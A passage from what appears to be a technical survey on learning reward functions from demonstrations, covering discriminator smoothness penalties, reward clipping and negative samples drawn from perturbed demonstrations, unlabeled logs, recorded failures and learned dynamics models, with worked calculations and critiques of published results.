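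They suspect that a discriminator overfits more easily to the quirks of human behaviour. For example, a person may pause to think. These demonstrators also chose when to stop, while the imitating agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The policy may therefore have been unable to match the human data exactly. Such differences would always let the discriminator tell the policy from a person, even when the policy does the task well.

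With human data, the reward −log(1 − D) performed better than the logit, and on the door task the discriminator did better without the expert's actions as input. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but offline inverse reinforcement learning often has to rely on human records, and rankings based on synthetic demonstrations may not hold for such data.

### Why a high return does not validate the reward

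Both studies judged a regularizer by the policy's true return, and both retrained the discriminator throughout, so states the policy exploited soon became negative samples. A good final return therefore shows that the successive rewards together guided the policy well, but any one of them could still have been badly wrong in states the policy wasn't visiting at the time.

The difference between on-policy and off-policy agents is consistent with this. An error in an unvisited state would mislead either kind of agent, but only the off-policy agent needed the penalty. In that experiment, the penalty probably helped mainly by stabilizing training, and an agent that trains stably can also exploit a wrong reward more effectively.

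Orsini and colleagues also used true return to select the best learning rates and normalization schemes, but someone who has only demonstrations can't measure it. For them, a regularizer that works across many settings is more useful than one that does equally well only after tuning.

Blondé and colleagues trained one reward in advance, using a method called random expert distillation, and kept it fixed. The agents got stuck at mediocre performance in every environment. The researchers didn't apply a gradient penalty to that reward, so the result can't show whether smoothness would have helped.

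### Robustness to noisy observations

Memarian and colleagues tested whether smoothness also helps a policy keep working when its sensors are noisy. For each state-action pair in the discriminator's training batch, their method uses ten steps of gradient ascent to look for the small shift in the state that changes D most. The penalty is the average size of the resulting change in D. A gradient penalty measures the slope at a single point, whereas this method can also detect a steep rise a short distance away.

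In one experiment, Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah policies were trained for 15 million steps with an on-policy algorithm, then tested with Gaussian noise added to their observations. Policies trained with a smoother discriminator outperformed both ordinary policies and those whose discriminator had received noisy observations during training. The change in each policy's action probabilities under small shifts was also measured, using 3,840 states from 30 trajectories. Policies that changed less at a given radius generally performed better under noise of a comparable size.

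The benefit depended on how the shifts were measured. Regularizing the discriminator did not improve robustness on HalfCheetah when the limit was on the largest change in any one coordinate instead of on Euclidean distance. Penalizing the policy's sensitivity helped on all three robots with either measure, so it seems the more reliable choice when sensor noise is the problem.

The training radius has to suit the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of Walker2d's 17 coordinates typically moves the state a Euclidean distance of 0.1·√17, or about 0.41, so a radius of 0.1 would be too small.

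Memarian and colleagues argue that dropout and weight decay match smoothness penalties only when observations are accurate. Their baselines included neither, so the experiments don't test this. The noise affected the policy's input, not the reward, and each noisy observation stayed near a real state. The results therefore show that smoothness can be useful near the data, but not how the reward behaves far from it.

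### Clipping the reward instead

In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran three algorithms with deterministic policies and two with stochastic ones 11 times per task, using different random seeds. On average, more than 36 percent of the deterministic runs diverged, while all the stochastic runs converged. In failed runs, D came very close to 1, where the reward −log(1 − D) grows without limit. Capping the reward is another way to deal with such extreme values.

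One of the stochastic methods was built on Soft Actor-Critic, which also uses bootstrapping, so bootstrapping alone doesn't explain the failures. The agent that Blondé and colleagues couldn't train without a penalty also had a deterministic policy, which may have contributed to its failure.

Wang and colleagues then capped the reward at 5 for one of the deterministic algorithms. This greatly reduced the number of failed runs, and the agent still needed about a tenth as much data as an on-policy method.

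They also offer a theory of why the logit reward is more stable than −log(1 − D): a smaller range of D produces rewards above any given cap. With a cap of 5, rewards are too high when D exceeds 0.99326 for −log(1 − D) and 0.99331 for the logit. The logit's range is indeed smaller, but by less than 1 percent, which is too little to explain a large difference in stability.

Orsini and colleagues found much less benefit from clipping. It helped significantly with a reward formula that contains an exponential, gave small gains with −log(1 − D), and made no difference with the other two. Their use of the 95th percentile as a score may explain the contrast, because clipping mainly helps runs that would otherwise fail, and those runs barely affect the 95th percentile.

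Clipping limits the size of the reward but not its slope, and the choice of cap matters when the reward is frozen. In the cart example, a cap of 5 on the climbing network still gives a return of 500 for parking at x = 5 or beyond, compared with 100 at the dock. A cap of 1, the highest reward at any demonstrated position, would remove the advantage of overshooting, but stopping at the dock would earn no more than driving past it.

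Penalties on the reward's size have a similar limitation. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) notes that a quadratic penalty controls the reward's magnitude but does not necessarily make it smooth. For language models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) from above and below, and also uses replay buffers and extra discriminator updates.

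### Recent results and smoother reward models

Newer experiments have found cases where smoothing does harm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, trained simulated traffic to behave like recorded human drivers. A standard discriminator sees a vehicle together with all its neighbours, so it can penalize a good driver because two other cars nearby have collided. DecompGAIL judges each vehicle separately against the road map and against each neighbour. A gradient penalty modestly improved the standard discriminator but worsened DecompGAIL, the better of the two. Guo, Wu and colleagues attribute the harm to collisions and departures from the road, abrupt events that a smooth reward represents poorly.

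The effect of the regularizer also depends on the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose and refine such formulas, and kept those that brought the policy's behaviour closest to the expert's. They compared the winning formula with −log(1 − D) under no regularization, weight decay, an entropy bonus, spectral normalization and a gradient penalty. The winning formula did better in three of the five cases.

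Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the reward model itself. In *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, they built the discriminator from a *diffusion model*, a network trained to predict the noise added to a data point. The model predicts the noise twice for each state-action pair, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "agent". The discriminator's logit is the prediction error under the agent label minus the error under the expert label.

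Across six tasks, this method matched or beat the alternatives, which included adversarial imitation with a gradient penalty. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, its success rate stayed above 95 percent when starting positions and targets varied twice as much as in the demonstrations, compared with 79 percent for the best alternative. The discriminator kept learning from the policy's behaviour during training, so this doesn't test a frozen reward.

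The evidence that the diffusion reward is smoother comes from a toy problem with one state coordinate and one action coordinate. The reward fell gradually as actions departed from the expert's, while the ordinary discriminator overfitted to the demonstrations. Lai and colleagues plotted only an unregularized discriminator for comparison, so a gradient penalty might have produced an equally smooth reward. The method also doesn't limit the slope far from the data. The logit is the difference between two squared errors, and if the network uses ReLU units, each error can grow with the square of the distance from the data.

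Energy-based methods avoid retraining the reward. An *energy* is a learned score that is low for expert-like behaviour, so its negative can serve as a reward. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes the usual two stages as estimating the energy from the expert's data, then training a policy with the negative energy as its reward.

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) applies this approach to simulated characters, and argues that a good reward should be both smooth and constant throughout training. To show that adversarial rewards can lack both properties, its experiments held the policy of an *AMP* agent fixed while the discriminator continued to train. The rewards still varied widely. *AMP* normally includes a gradient penalty at the demonstrations, which is evidently not enough to keep the reward steady.

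The energy-based reward stayed fixed during policy training and still produced motions comparable to those of *AMP*, which is encouraging for frozen rewards. But the model learns its energy from noisy copies of the expert's data, so training shapes the reward only within the range of that noise around the data.

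## Negative samples made by perturbing demonstrations

Adding noise to demonstrations is an easy way to make negative samples offline, because it needs no policy data, dynamics model or second dataset. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) used it to shape a value function in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*. They argue that a state near the demonstrations but not in them is probably worse than its demonstrated neighbour, because otherwise the expert would have gone there.

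### A value function that falls with distance

In their setting the reward is already known: −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal. The value of a state is then minus the number of steps the expert needs from there. Demonstrations determine this value only at states the expert visits. The method, called VINS, extends it to any other state s using the nearest expert state s̄:

$$V(s) = V(\bar{s}) - \lambda \|s - \bar{s}\|$$

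Training approximates this rule by sampling. It adds Gaussian noise to a demonstrated state s to get s̃, then pushes V(s̃) towards V(s) − λ‖s − s̃‖. If the expert is 10 steps from the goal at s, so that V(s) = −10, and λ = 2, a perturbed state 0.5 away gets a target of −10 − 2 × 0.5 = −11.

The loss treats s as the nearest expert state to s̃, which is roughly right only if the noise moves the state away from the demonstrations rather than along them. Luo and colleagues expect the noise to do this when the demonstrations form a thin set in a high-dimensional space. If the demonstrations vary locally in 2 of 17 coordinates, equal noise in every coordinate puts, on average, 15/17 of its squared length into directions that leave the set. The method suits the cart badly because the cart's demonstrations fill the whole interval from 0 to 1. Small noise added at x = 0.5 produces another demonstrated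 position, so the loss lowers the value of good behaviour. Only noise added near the ends of the interval gives useful negatives.

VINS first gets an action from a network trained by *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised learning to copy the expert's actions. It then samples random actions near that one, predicts the next state for each with a learned dynamics model, and takes the action whose predicted next state has the highest value.

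Luo and colleagues proved that such a policy stays within a distance ε of the expert's states if the dynamics are *locally correctable*, meaning that from any state within ε, some action close to the expert's brings the robot to within cε, where c is less than 1. An action that leaves the robot more than ε away incurs a penalty at least λ(1 − c)ε larger than the correcting action's. Let κ be the most that such an action could gain in other ways, such as through faster progress or errors in the value function and the dynamics model. The policy then chooses the correcting action if λ ≥ κ/((1 − c)ε). For κ = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, λ has to be at least 20. The dynamics are not locally correctable for a robot that has fallen off a cliff, and no choice of λ helps in that case.

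They tested the method on a simulated arm that picks up or pushes a block, with 100 or 200 demonstrations. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Pick, 100 | Pick, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 66.8 | 82.0 | 37.3 | 51.3 |
| VINS | 75.7 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 55.2 |
| VINS without negatives | 48.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 38.7 |
| VINS, searching all actions | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
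| VINS, true dynamics | 76.3 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 63.8 |
| VINS, true dynamics, searching all actions | 51.4 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

Following the learned value function worked worse than copying the expert when the function was trained without negative samples, but better when it was trained with them. The advantage over copying was clearest when there were few demonstrations.

But the negative samples worked only when the search over actions was restricted. Luo and colleagues suspect the restriction is needed because the dynamics model is inaccurate for unfamiliar actions. Model error can't be the whole explanation, because searching all actions still lowered performance by 8 to 25 percentage points when the true dynamics replaced the model. Some of that loss may occur because a random search over a wider range is coarser. The rest probably comes from the value function, which is still wrong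 for states farther from the demonstrations than the added noise reaches.

### A reward built from expected future features

Azad and colleagues apply the idea to a reward learned from demonstrations alone. Their method, SR-Reward, uses the *successor representation*, which describes a state by the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state. Continuous states are too numerous to count, so SR-Reward counts features instead. An encoder network turns the state into a vector of non-negative features that sum to 1, and the method appends the action to give φ(s, a). A second network outputs a vector M(s, a), the expected discounted sum of these features under the expert's policy. It learns by temporal differences: training pushes M(s, a) towards

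$$\phi(s, a) + \gamma M(s', a')$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the demonstration. The reward is the Euclidean norm of M(s, a).

Azad and colleagues interpret this norm as a count of how often the expert visited the pair. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018), which they rely on, showed that the norm grows with the number of visits during learning, because the estimates start at zero and rise with each visit. After convergence, however, the entries sum to 1/(1 − γ) for every state, regardless of how often the expert visited it.

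The same is true of the state features in M, because they sum to 1 at every step. Their converged Euclidean norm still differs between states, but this reflects how repetitive the expert's future is, not visit counts. At γ = 0.99 the entries sum to 100, so the norm is 100 if the expert's future activates a single feature and 20 if it spreads evenly over 25 features.

SR-Reward does not quite converge to this either, because another loss penalizes rewards above 1 on the demonstrations. With 128 state features, a sum of 100 requires a norm of at least 8.8, so the two losses conflict and the network converges to a compromise between them. The visit-count interpretation is therefore at best a loose motivation for the method.

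More importantly, the losses described so far use only expert data. None of them lowers the reward anywhere else, so that depends entirely on the negative samples. For each recorded pair, SR-Reward:

1. adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every coordinate of the state and the action;
2. encodes the perturbed state and measures the distance d between the original and perturbed feature-and-action vectors;
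3. computes a decay factor, α = exp(−d/σ²);
4. trains the perturbed pair's reward towards α times the original pair's reward, using a squared-error loss.

Azad and colleagues used σ = 0.3 for some groups of tasks and σ = 3 for others. With σ = 0.3, a pair at a distance of 0.1 keeps exp(−0.1/0.09), or 33 percent, of the reward. With σ = 3, a pair at a distance of 1 keeps exp(−1/9), or 89 percent.

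The decay also can't be steeper than the network's slope limit, if it has one. Falling from 1 to 0.33 over a distance of 0.1 takes a slope of 6.7, so a reward with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the same feature space can't fit that negative sample.

SR-Reward also adds the perturbed pairs to the data on which the offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy. Each pair has its own reward but keeps the original next state, which is generally wrong because no one simulated the perturbed action.

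### What the experiments show

Azad and colleagues learned a reward from ten demonstrations in a two-dimensional maze and plotted it over the whole space for moves in each of the four directions. The reward for moving left was highest where the expert had moved left. The network also gave high rewards in regions the expert never entered, but only when it was trained without negatives. Noise can cover much of a two-dimensional maze, but not much of a robot's state space.

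A second test used Relocate, a task in which a simulated hand moves a ball to a target. The test added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to expert trajectories and summed the learned rewards. Without negative samples, the corrupted trajectories scored about as well as the originals until the noise was large. With negative samples, the total dropped at a noise level of 0.1 and then fell much more steeply.

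This confirms that training achieved the loss's objective, but it is weak evidence about exploitation. The corruption is the same kind of noise that produced the negatives, and 0.1 is the value of β used to train on the hand tasks. A policy that exploits a reward reaches states through the robot's dynamics, and those states need not resemble noisy demonstrations.

*PROF* (2025) uses a similar comparison to choose between candidate reward functions. It scores each by how often it ranks expert trajectories above both other recorded trajectories and noise-perturbed ones. A reward trained on perturbed negatives should pass the noise comparison almost automatically, so only the comparison with other recorded behaviour provides independent evidence.

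The ablation measured how negatives affect the policy on three robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark: picking up a cube, stacking one cube on another and turning a faucet. Policies trained with negatives did about as well as those trained without them, or better, and the benefit was larger on the harder tasks. The exponential decay also worked better than the subtraction used in VINS, especially at stacking, possibly because subtracting λd can give a negative target, which a reward defined as a norm can't reach.

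Lower rewards off the data may not be the only cause of the improvement. Perturbed copies of the demonstrations also train the policy to act in slightly wrong states, and training on noisy inputs can make a policy more robust regardless of the reward. If the runs without negatives also lacked these copies, the ablation measures both effects together. A cleaner ablation would keep the copies in the policy's data and remove only the loss on negative samples.

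A separate experiment compared the complete SR-Reward method with behavioural cloning. SR-Reward scored 47.2 on the faucet task and 71.0 on stacking, while behavioural cloning scored 19.7 and 53.0. Scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 38 to 50, so the stacking gap is only about 0.4 standard deviations. The scores come from checkpoints chosen by their performance in the simulator. These gains don't measure the effect of negative sampling, because behavioural cloning has no reward or value function.

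### Choosing the noise and the decay

Azad and colleagues trained policies on the stacking task over a grid of values for β and σ. Performance tended to fall when either was large. They suggest that a large β produces samples too far from the demonstrations to be useful, and that a large σ gives expert and perturbed behaviour nearly the same reward. Their rule of thumb is to compute the standard deviation of each state and action coordinate in the demonstrations, set β to roughly the median of these, and make σ three to seven times β.

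The resulting decay can vary across the published settings. Noise with standard deviation β in n action coordinates typically moves the action by about β√n. The table gives the decay for that distance alone, assuming the stacking arm has seven action coordinates.

| Task | β | σ | Typical action distance | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (6 action coordinates) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 76% |
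| Relocate (30) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.2% |
| Stacking (7) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 41% |

HalfCheetah and Relocate have the same ratio of σ to β, yet a typical negative keeps three quarters of the reward in one and almost none in the other. The extra action coordinates are only part of the reason. The formula divides the distance by σ², so shrinking β and σ together makes the decay harsher. On HalfCheetah, dividing both by 10 would reduce the share kept from 76 to 7 percent. It is safer to decide what share α the reward should keep at some distance d, and then compute

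$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ln(1/\alpha)}}$$

To keep half the reward at a distance of 0.5, σ should be 0.85.

Normalized features cause a further problem, because two vectors of non-negative features that each sum to 1 are at most √2 apart, however different the states are. So at σ = 3, a change of state alone cannot lower the target below exp(−√2/9), or 85 percent of the expert's reward. If the noise happened to produce a fallen HalfCheetah that repeats an expert's action, its target would still be at least that high. At σ = 0.3 the limit is close to zero, so it does no harm.

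Noise of equal size in every coordinate can be far too large for some and too small for others. Luo and colleagues scale the noise in each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. For the walker whose tilt varies by only 0.01 radians, negatives made this way almost never tilt by more than a few hundredths of a radian, so they include no falls. Scaling by each coordinate's physical range would produce negatives farther from the demonstrations, but more of them would be physically impossible.

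A single noise level also leaves a gap close to the data. In 17 dimensions, Gaussian noise with β = 1 puts most samples about √17, or 4.1, from the original state, and fewer than one in a thousand are within half that distance. The negatives form a shell around each demonstrated state, so the reward between the state and the shell depends on how the network interpolates. Drawing β from a range of values for each sample would fill the gap.

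### When distance does not mean worse behaviour

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the demonstrator, add increasing noise to the cloned policy's actions, and learn a reward that ranks the less noisy trajectories higher. This ranking assumes that more noise makes the policy perform worse. In their tests, performance on average fell almost steadily as the noise increased, but small amounts of noise left it about the same.

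The exponential decay has the opposite shape, falling fastest right next to the demonstrations. At σ = 0.3, a distance of 0.02 reduces the reward by 20 percent. Squaring the distance in the exponent would make the decay flat near the data, which fits this evidence better. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) fits a sigmoid curve to the relationship between noise and performance instead of fixing its shape in advance. However, it measures performance with an initial learned reward, so errors in that reward affect the curve.

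An average decline can also hide large differences between states. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that the harm from noise can be random, depending on whether it affects a vital state. For example, a robot arm can hold a cube in the same place with its elbow raised or lowered, and the two poses might be 1.0 apart in joint angles. Opening the gripper by 0.02 might drop the cube. If the encoder preserved these distances, at σ = 0.3 the harmless change of pose would leave almost none of the reward, while dropping the cube would leave 80 percent of it.

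Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving the value function only the positions of the relevant parts, such as the block, gripper and arm, and choosing by hand which of these to perturb for each task. They also doubt that Gaussian noise makes sense for images, and suggest perturbing a learned representation instead. SR-Reward measures distance in a learned representation, but it trains the encoder to predict the next state's features, which doesn't require the encoder to ignore a harmless change of pose.

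Detours fail for a different reason, which is that they can be as good as the demonstrated route. Suppose a robot can walk around either side of a table, both routes are equally long, and every demonstration goes left. The expert goes left out of habit, not because it judges the right side to be worse, so negatives on the right are false negatives. They do little harm until something blocks the left side. Then the learned reward gives the robot no reason to go right.

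The most harmful false negatives may be recovery moves. Luo and colleagues warn against penalizing actions just because the expert never took them, since a policy that has drifted off course needs such actions to return. VINS therefore perturbs only states, while SR-Reward also perturbs actions.

For example, suppose an expert pair has a reward of 1, σ = 0.3, and the robot has drifted 0.1 away from the expert's state. Copying the expert's action there has a target reward of 0.33. A correction that differs from the expert's action by 0.1 is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 away from the expert pair, so its target is 0.21. With accurate dynamics, the correction would still be worthwhile, because it loses 0.12 once and then earns 1 per step instead of 0.33. But in the perturbed transitions that SR-Reward adds to the policy's data, every action leads back to the expert's next state. Copying the expert then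 appears to fix the drift as well as the correction does, so the correction looks strictly worse because its reward is lower. Predicting the next state with a dynamics model, as VINS does, would remove this error to the extent that the model is accurate.

### Far from the demonstrations

Azad and colleagues state that their negatives work only near the demonstrations and do not prevent overestimated rewards further away. They recommend the method for offline training, where the policy has less opportunity to explore, and not for online training.

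Azad and colleagues tested this limit on HalfCheetah. They trained the reward offline, then used it to train a new policy online for a million gradient steps with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. Even with negative sampling, the policy performed notably worse than one trained on the true reward. They attribute the drop to wrong rewards in regions far from the demonstrations. An uninformative reward could also lower the true return. Plotting the learned return alongside the true return would help distinguish these explanations.

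SR-Reward's architecture at least keeps distant rewards bounded. Without normalized features, a ReLU network's output vector would eventually change linearly along any ray, and its norm would grow without limit unless the vector stopped changing. Negatives near the data could not prevent this growth. Since the encoder's features sum to 1, the second network receives bounded inputs as long as the actions are bounded, and the reward levels off. No loss determines that level, though, so it may be higher than the reward at the dock, the goal or any other demonstrated state.

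Offline training does not remove the problem either, because an algorithm that searches freely against the frozen reward has the same opportunity to find overestimates as TD3 had. An offline algorithm that keeps its policy close to the recorded actions may never query the reward far from them, in which case the algorithm itself helps prevent exploitation. Raising β would push the negatives further out, but a policy can reach only a tiny fraction of the states that large random noise produces, and large values of β made the policy worse in the grid search on the stacking task.

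## Negative samples from other data, learned dynamics and adversarial search

Adding noise to demonstrations only produces negatives close to the demonstrations. To lower the reward further out, training needs negatives from somewhere else, but the same loss can serve for any source. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, write it as a difference of two averages:

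$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim p}\,[r(s,a)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[r(s,a)]$$

Here r is the reward network, p is the distribution that supplies the negatives, and 𝒟 is the dataset. Kharyal and colleagues suggest this loss for offline data but did not test it in their experiments.

The first average lowers the reward on the negatives. Alone, it would lower the reward everywhere, because the easiest way to reduce it is to subtract a constant from the network's output. Kharyal and colleagues learn a reward from trajectories that people have rated, and their main loss would not prevent this. It depends only on how the reward ranks the trajectories, so subtracting a constant at every step doesn't change the loss when the trajectories are equally long. They also add a small penalty on the squared reward, which limits how low the reward can go but doesn't stop it from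 becoming negative. If the reward is negative at every step in a task where falling ends the episode, the best policy is to fall immediately. Including the second average in the loss removes the incentive to subtract a constant, because the constant cancels between the two averages.

The loss still doesn't limit the scale of the reward. If the data score higher than the negatives on average, doubling every reward doubles the gap, so the loss can fall without bound. Limiting the network's slope to k prevents this. The loss is the Wasserstein critic's objective with its sign reversed, so under that limit it can't fall below −k times the Kantorovich distance between the negatives and the data. A penalty on the squared reward also works if it covers both the negatives and the data.

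The loss pushes the reward down for inputs that are more common among the negatives than in the data, and up for inputs that are less common. Good behaviour therefore becomes a false negative when it is more common among the negatives than in the data.

### Unlabeled recordings

Robots accumulate logs from old policies, scripted motions and human operators, and most of them have no reward labels. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov et al., 2020) uses such logs as negatives. Its method, ORIL, trains a discriminator to output 1 on demonstration states and 0 on logged states. It then scores every recorded state with the discriminator and trains a policy on the scored data with an offline algorithm.

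The log may contain successes. Suppose a share η of its states are good and distributed as in the demonstrations, and the rest are bad states that the expert never visits. With unlimited data, the best discriminator outputs 1/(1 + η) on good states and 0 on bad ones. At η = 0.4, good states get 0.71, still far above the bad ones. With limited data, however, a flexible network can memorize which states came from the demonstrations, and may then give 1 to a demonstrated grasp and 0 to an equally good grasp from the log.

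*Positive-unlabeled learning* treats the log as a mixture of good and bad states instead of labelling all of it bad. Xu and Denil brought it to reward learning. Let ℓ = −log(1 − D) be the loss at a state labelled 0. Its average over the log is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[\ell] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell]$$

Training should use only the last term, but nobody has marked the bad states. Rearranging gives that term as the average over the log minus η times the average over good states, and the demonstrations can stand in for the good states. The whole loss is then

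$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[-\log D] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[\ell] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\ell]\Big)$$

For example, if η = 0.4 and a discriminator outputs 0.9 on good states and 0.2 on bad ones, the loss ℓ is 2.30 on good states and 0.22 on bad ones. Its average over the log is 0.4 × 2.30 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 1.05. Of this, 0.92 penalizes the discriminator for correctly giving good states a high score. The correction subtracts that 0.92 and leaves the 0.13 from bad states.

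The estimated loss on bad states can be negative, even though the true loss can't. If the network has memorized the demonstrations and outputs 0.99 on them and 0.1 on the whole log, the estimate is 0.11 − 0.4 × 4.61 = −1.74. Without the floor at zero, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing D on the demonstrations towards 1. Xu and Denil allow the floor to be slightly below zero to account for noise in small batches. The logistic version of the loss in their paper mistakenly swaps the expert and policy averages inside the maximum, but Orsini and colleagues print it correctly.

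The share η is usually unknown, and guessing either too low or too high causes problems. If the true share is 0.4 and the guess is 0.1, the best output on good states is 0.25, lower than the 0.71 from the uncorrected loss. If the guess is 0.7, the estimate for the discriminator in the example is 1.05 − 0.7 × 2.30 = −0.56. The floor then applies, and training stops lowering the bad states' scores while they are still at 0.2.

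### The mixed record of the correction

Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on a simulated arm that moves blocks, with small camera images as input. Each task had 8,000 recorded episodes, about a quarter of them successful, and they used between 161 and 298 of the successes as demonstrations. The table gives average returns on two of the four tasks.

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
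| Copying the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Reward of 1 on demonstrations, 0 on the log | 58 | 208 |
| Discriminator with general regularization | 173 | 232 |
| The same, plus positive-unlabeled loss | 214 | 257 |
| The same, plus a constraint on early images | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The fixed labels in the second row are what a discriminator would output if it had memorized all its training data. General regularization, which here means randomly altering the images and training the discriminator on only half of the log, already recovers much of the lost performance on the sliding task. The rewards for the other half then come from a network that was never trained to give those states 0.

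The constraint in the fifth row prevents the discriminator from using the first ten images of an episode, recorded before the arm has done anything useful, to distinguish demonstrations from logged data. The constraint helped with sliding but made stacking worse, while the positive-unlabeled loss helped with both.

These results are good evidence about false negatives, but they hardly test reward exploitation, because ORIL's policy learns by copying recorded actions that its critic rates above the policy's own, and the reward network scores only recorded states. Żołna and colleagues tried an ordinary off-policy imitation algorithm on the same kind of fixed data, and its returns were close to zero. Errors in the critic could explain that failure just as well as errors in the reward could.

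The correction has had mixed results online. Blondé and colleagues found that it fell short of expert performance on every simulated robot they tested. On Hopper, the return stalled at about 1,000, while the expert's was about 4,112. Hopper's true reward includes 1 per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so an agent that only stood still would score about the same. Blondé and colleagues note that the method's inventors designed it for tasks with visual input.

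In the large study by Orsini and colleagues, however, this loss was the best regularizer on the two tasks with human demonstrations. This is a little surprising, because the correction assumes that all demonstrations are good, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the human hammering demonstrations were failures. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Orsini and colleagues got the best results from this loss with a very low discriminator learning rate, whereas Blondé and colleagues kept the original paper's settings. A guess of η = 0.7 worked well on most tasks in the larger study. The floor helped on the walking robots, but removing it was much better on the robot-hand tasks.

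Xu and Denil also use the same loss to decide where to trust a reward. They fit a reward network to states with known rewards, then train a discriminator with those states as positives and the agent's own states as unlabeled data. They set the reward to zero wherever the discriminator's output D is 0.5 or less. This only works if rewards are never negative, since otherwise an agent could avoid negative rewards by moving to states where the reward is set to zero. The discriminator is a network that extrapolates too, so its output can be wrongly above 0.5 for a distant state.

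Unlabeled logs can supply negatives only for the states they contain. A log of the cart between 0 and 0.6, however large, adds no negatives past the dock.

### Recorded failures

A recording that is known to have failed is more informative than one of unknown quality, but most of a failed attempt may be fine. A robot that drops a cube at the last moment first reached for it, grasped it and lifted it correctly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, deal with this by weighting states by time. They consider tasks with *trap states*, from which no action can lead to the goal, and assume that every failed trajectory ends in one. Their reward network learns by regression towards w(t) at step t of a success and −w(t) at step t of a failure, where

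$$w(t) = 1 - (1 - q_t)^t, \qquad q_t = \frac{1 - e^{\alpha t}}{1 - e^{\alpha T}}$$

Here T is the trajectory's length, and q_t rises from 0 at the start of the trajectory to 1 at the end. A larger α concentrates the weight near the end. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 8 are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.97. The reach and the grasp therefore get labels near zero, and the drop gets a label near −1.

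Li and colleagues present w(t) as approximately the probability that the robot is already trapped at step t. Their derivation assumes a constant chance of getting trapped at each step, but then substitutes a chance that grows with time into the final formula. The probability of having avoided being trapped should instead be the product of the separate chances of avoiding it at each earlier step. In the example, this makes the probability of being trapped 0.15 at step 5 and 0.63 at step 8, well below the published weights, so the formula is better understood as a heuristic with a tunable shape.

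In a maze with hidden traps, this heuristic method had an average return of 253, compared with 196 for the best alternative, which also learned from failures. In a harder maze, the returns were 201 and 114. Replacing the weights with constant labels of 1 and −1 slowed learning and lowered the final return, especially in the harder maze. Training on only successes or only failures also did worse than training on both.

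However, the failures came from the agent's own attempts during training, and each round added new ones to the reward's dataset. A state the agent exploited could therefore soon become a negative sample, as in adversarial imitation. An offline version would need a dataset that already contains the relevant failures. For tasks without a clear goal, Li and colleagues sort trajectories into successes and failures by their true return, which is not available in inverse reinforcement learning.

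Robot video datasets contain mostly successes, so some recent reward models learn from altered copies. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays a successful video up to some point and then backwards, and trains the model to predict falling progress during the reversed part. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) pairs a successful video with the instruction for a different task, or cuts it off before the end.

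Altered videos train a model to detect when a robot undoes its work, stops short or does the wrong task. But every image in them comes from a recording of a success. A video of the cart played backwards shows the same positions between 0 and 1 as the original, and no rewound video shows a cube on the floor. If the reward depends on single images, these methods add little coverage beyond the original recordings.

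### Rollouts in a learned model

A learned dynamics model can produce states that nobody has recorded. *CLARE*, the offline method of Yue and colleagues, uses one to find out where the current policy would go, and lowers the reward there:

1. Train several neural networks on all recorded transitions, each predicting a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Use the largest predicted spread as the measure of uncertainty.
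2. Give each recorded state-action pair a weight, as described below.
3. Train the policy inside the model with Soft Actor-Critic, using the current reward.
4. Lower the reward on pairs that the policy visits in the model, and raise it on the weighted data. Then go back to step 3.

The reward is trained on the general loss, with rollouts from the learned dynamics model as the negatives, plus a penalty on the squared reward. This corrects the reward much as online adversarial imitation does, except that the cart overshoots the dock only in the model.

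The weights determine which data the reward should favour. Initially, the expert's pairs share all the weight equally. *CLARE* then takes the weight from expert pairs where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold u and spreads it evenly over all recorded pairs, expert or not, with uncertainty at most u.

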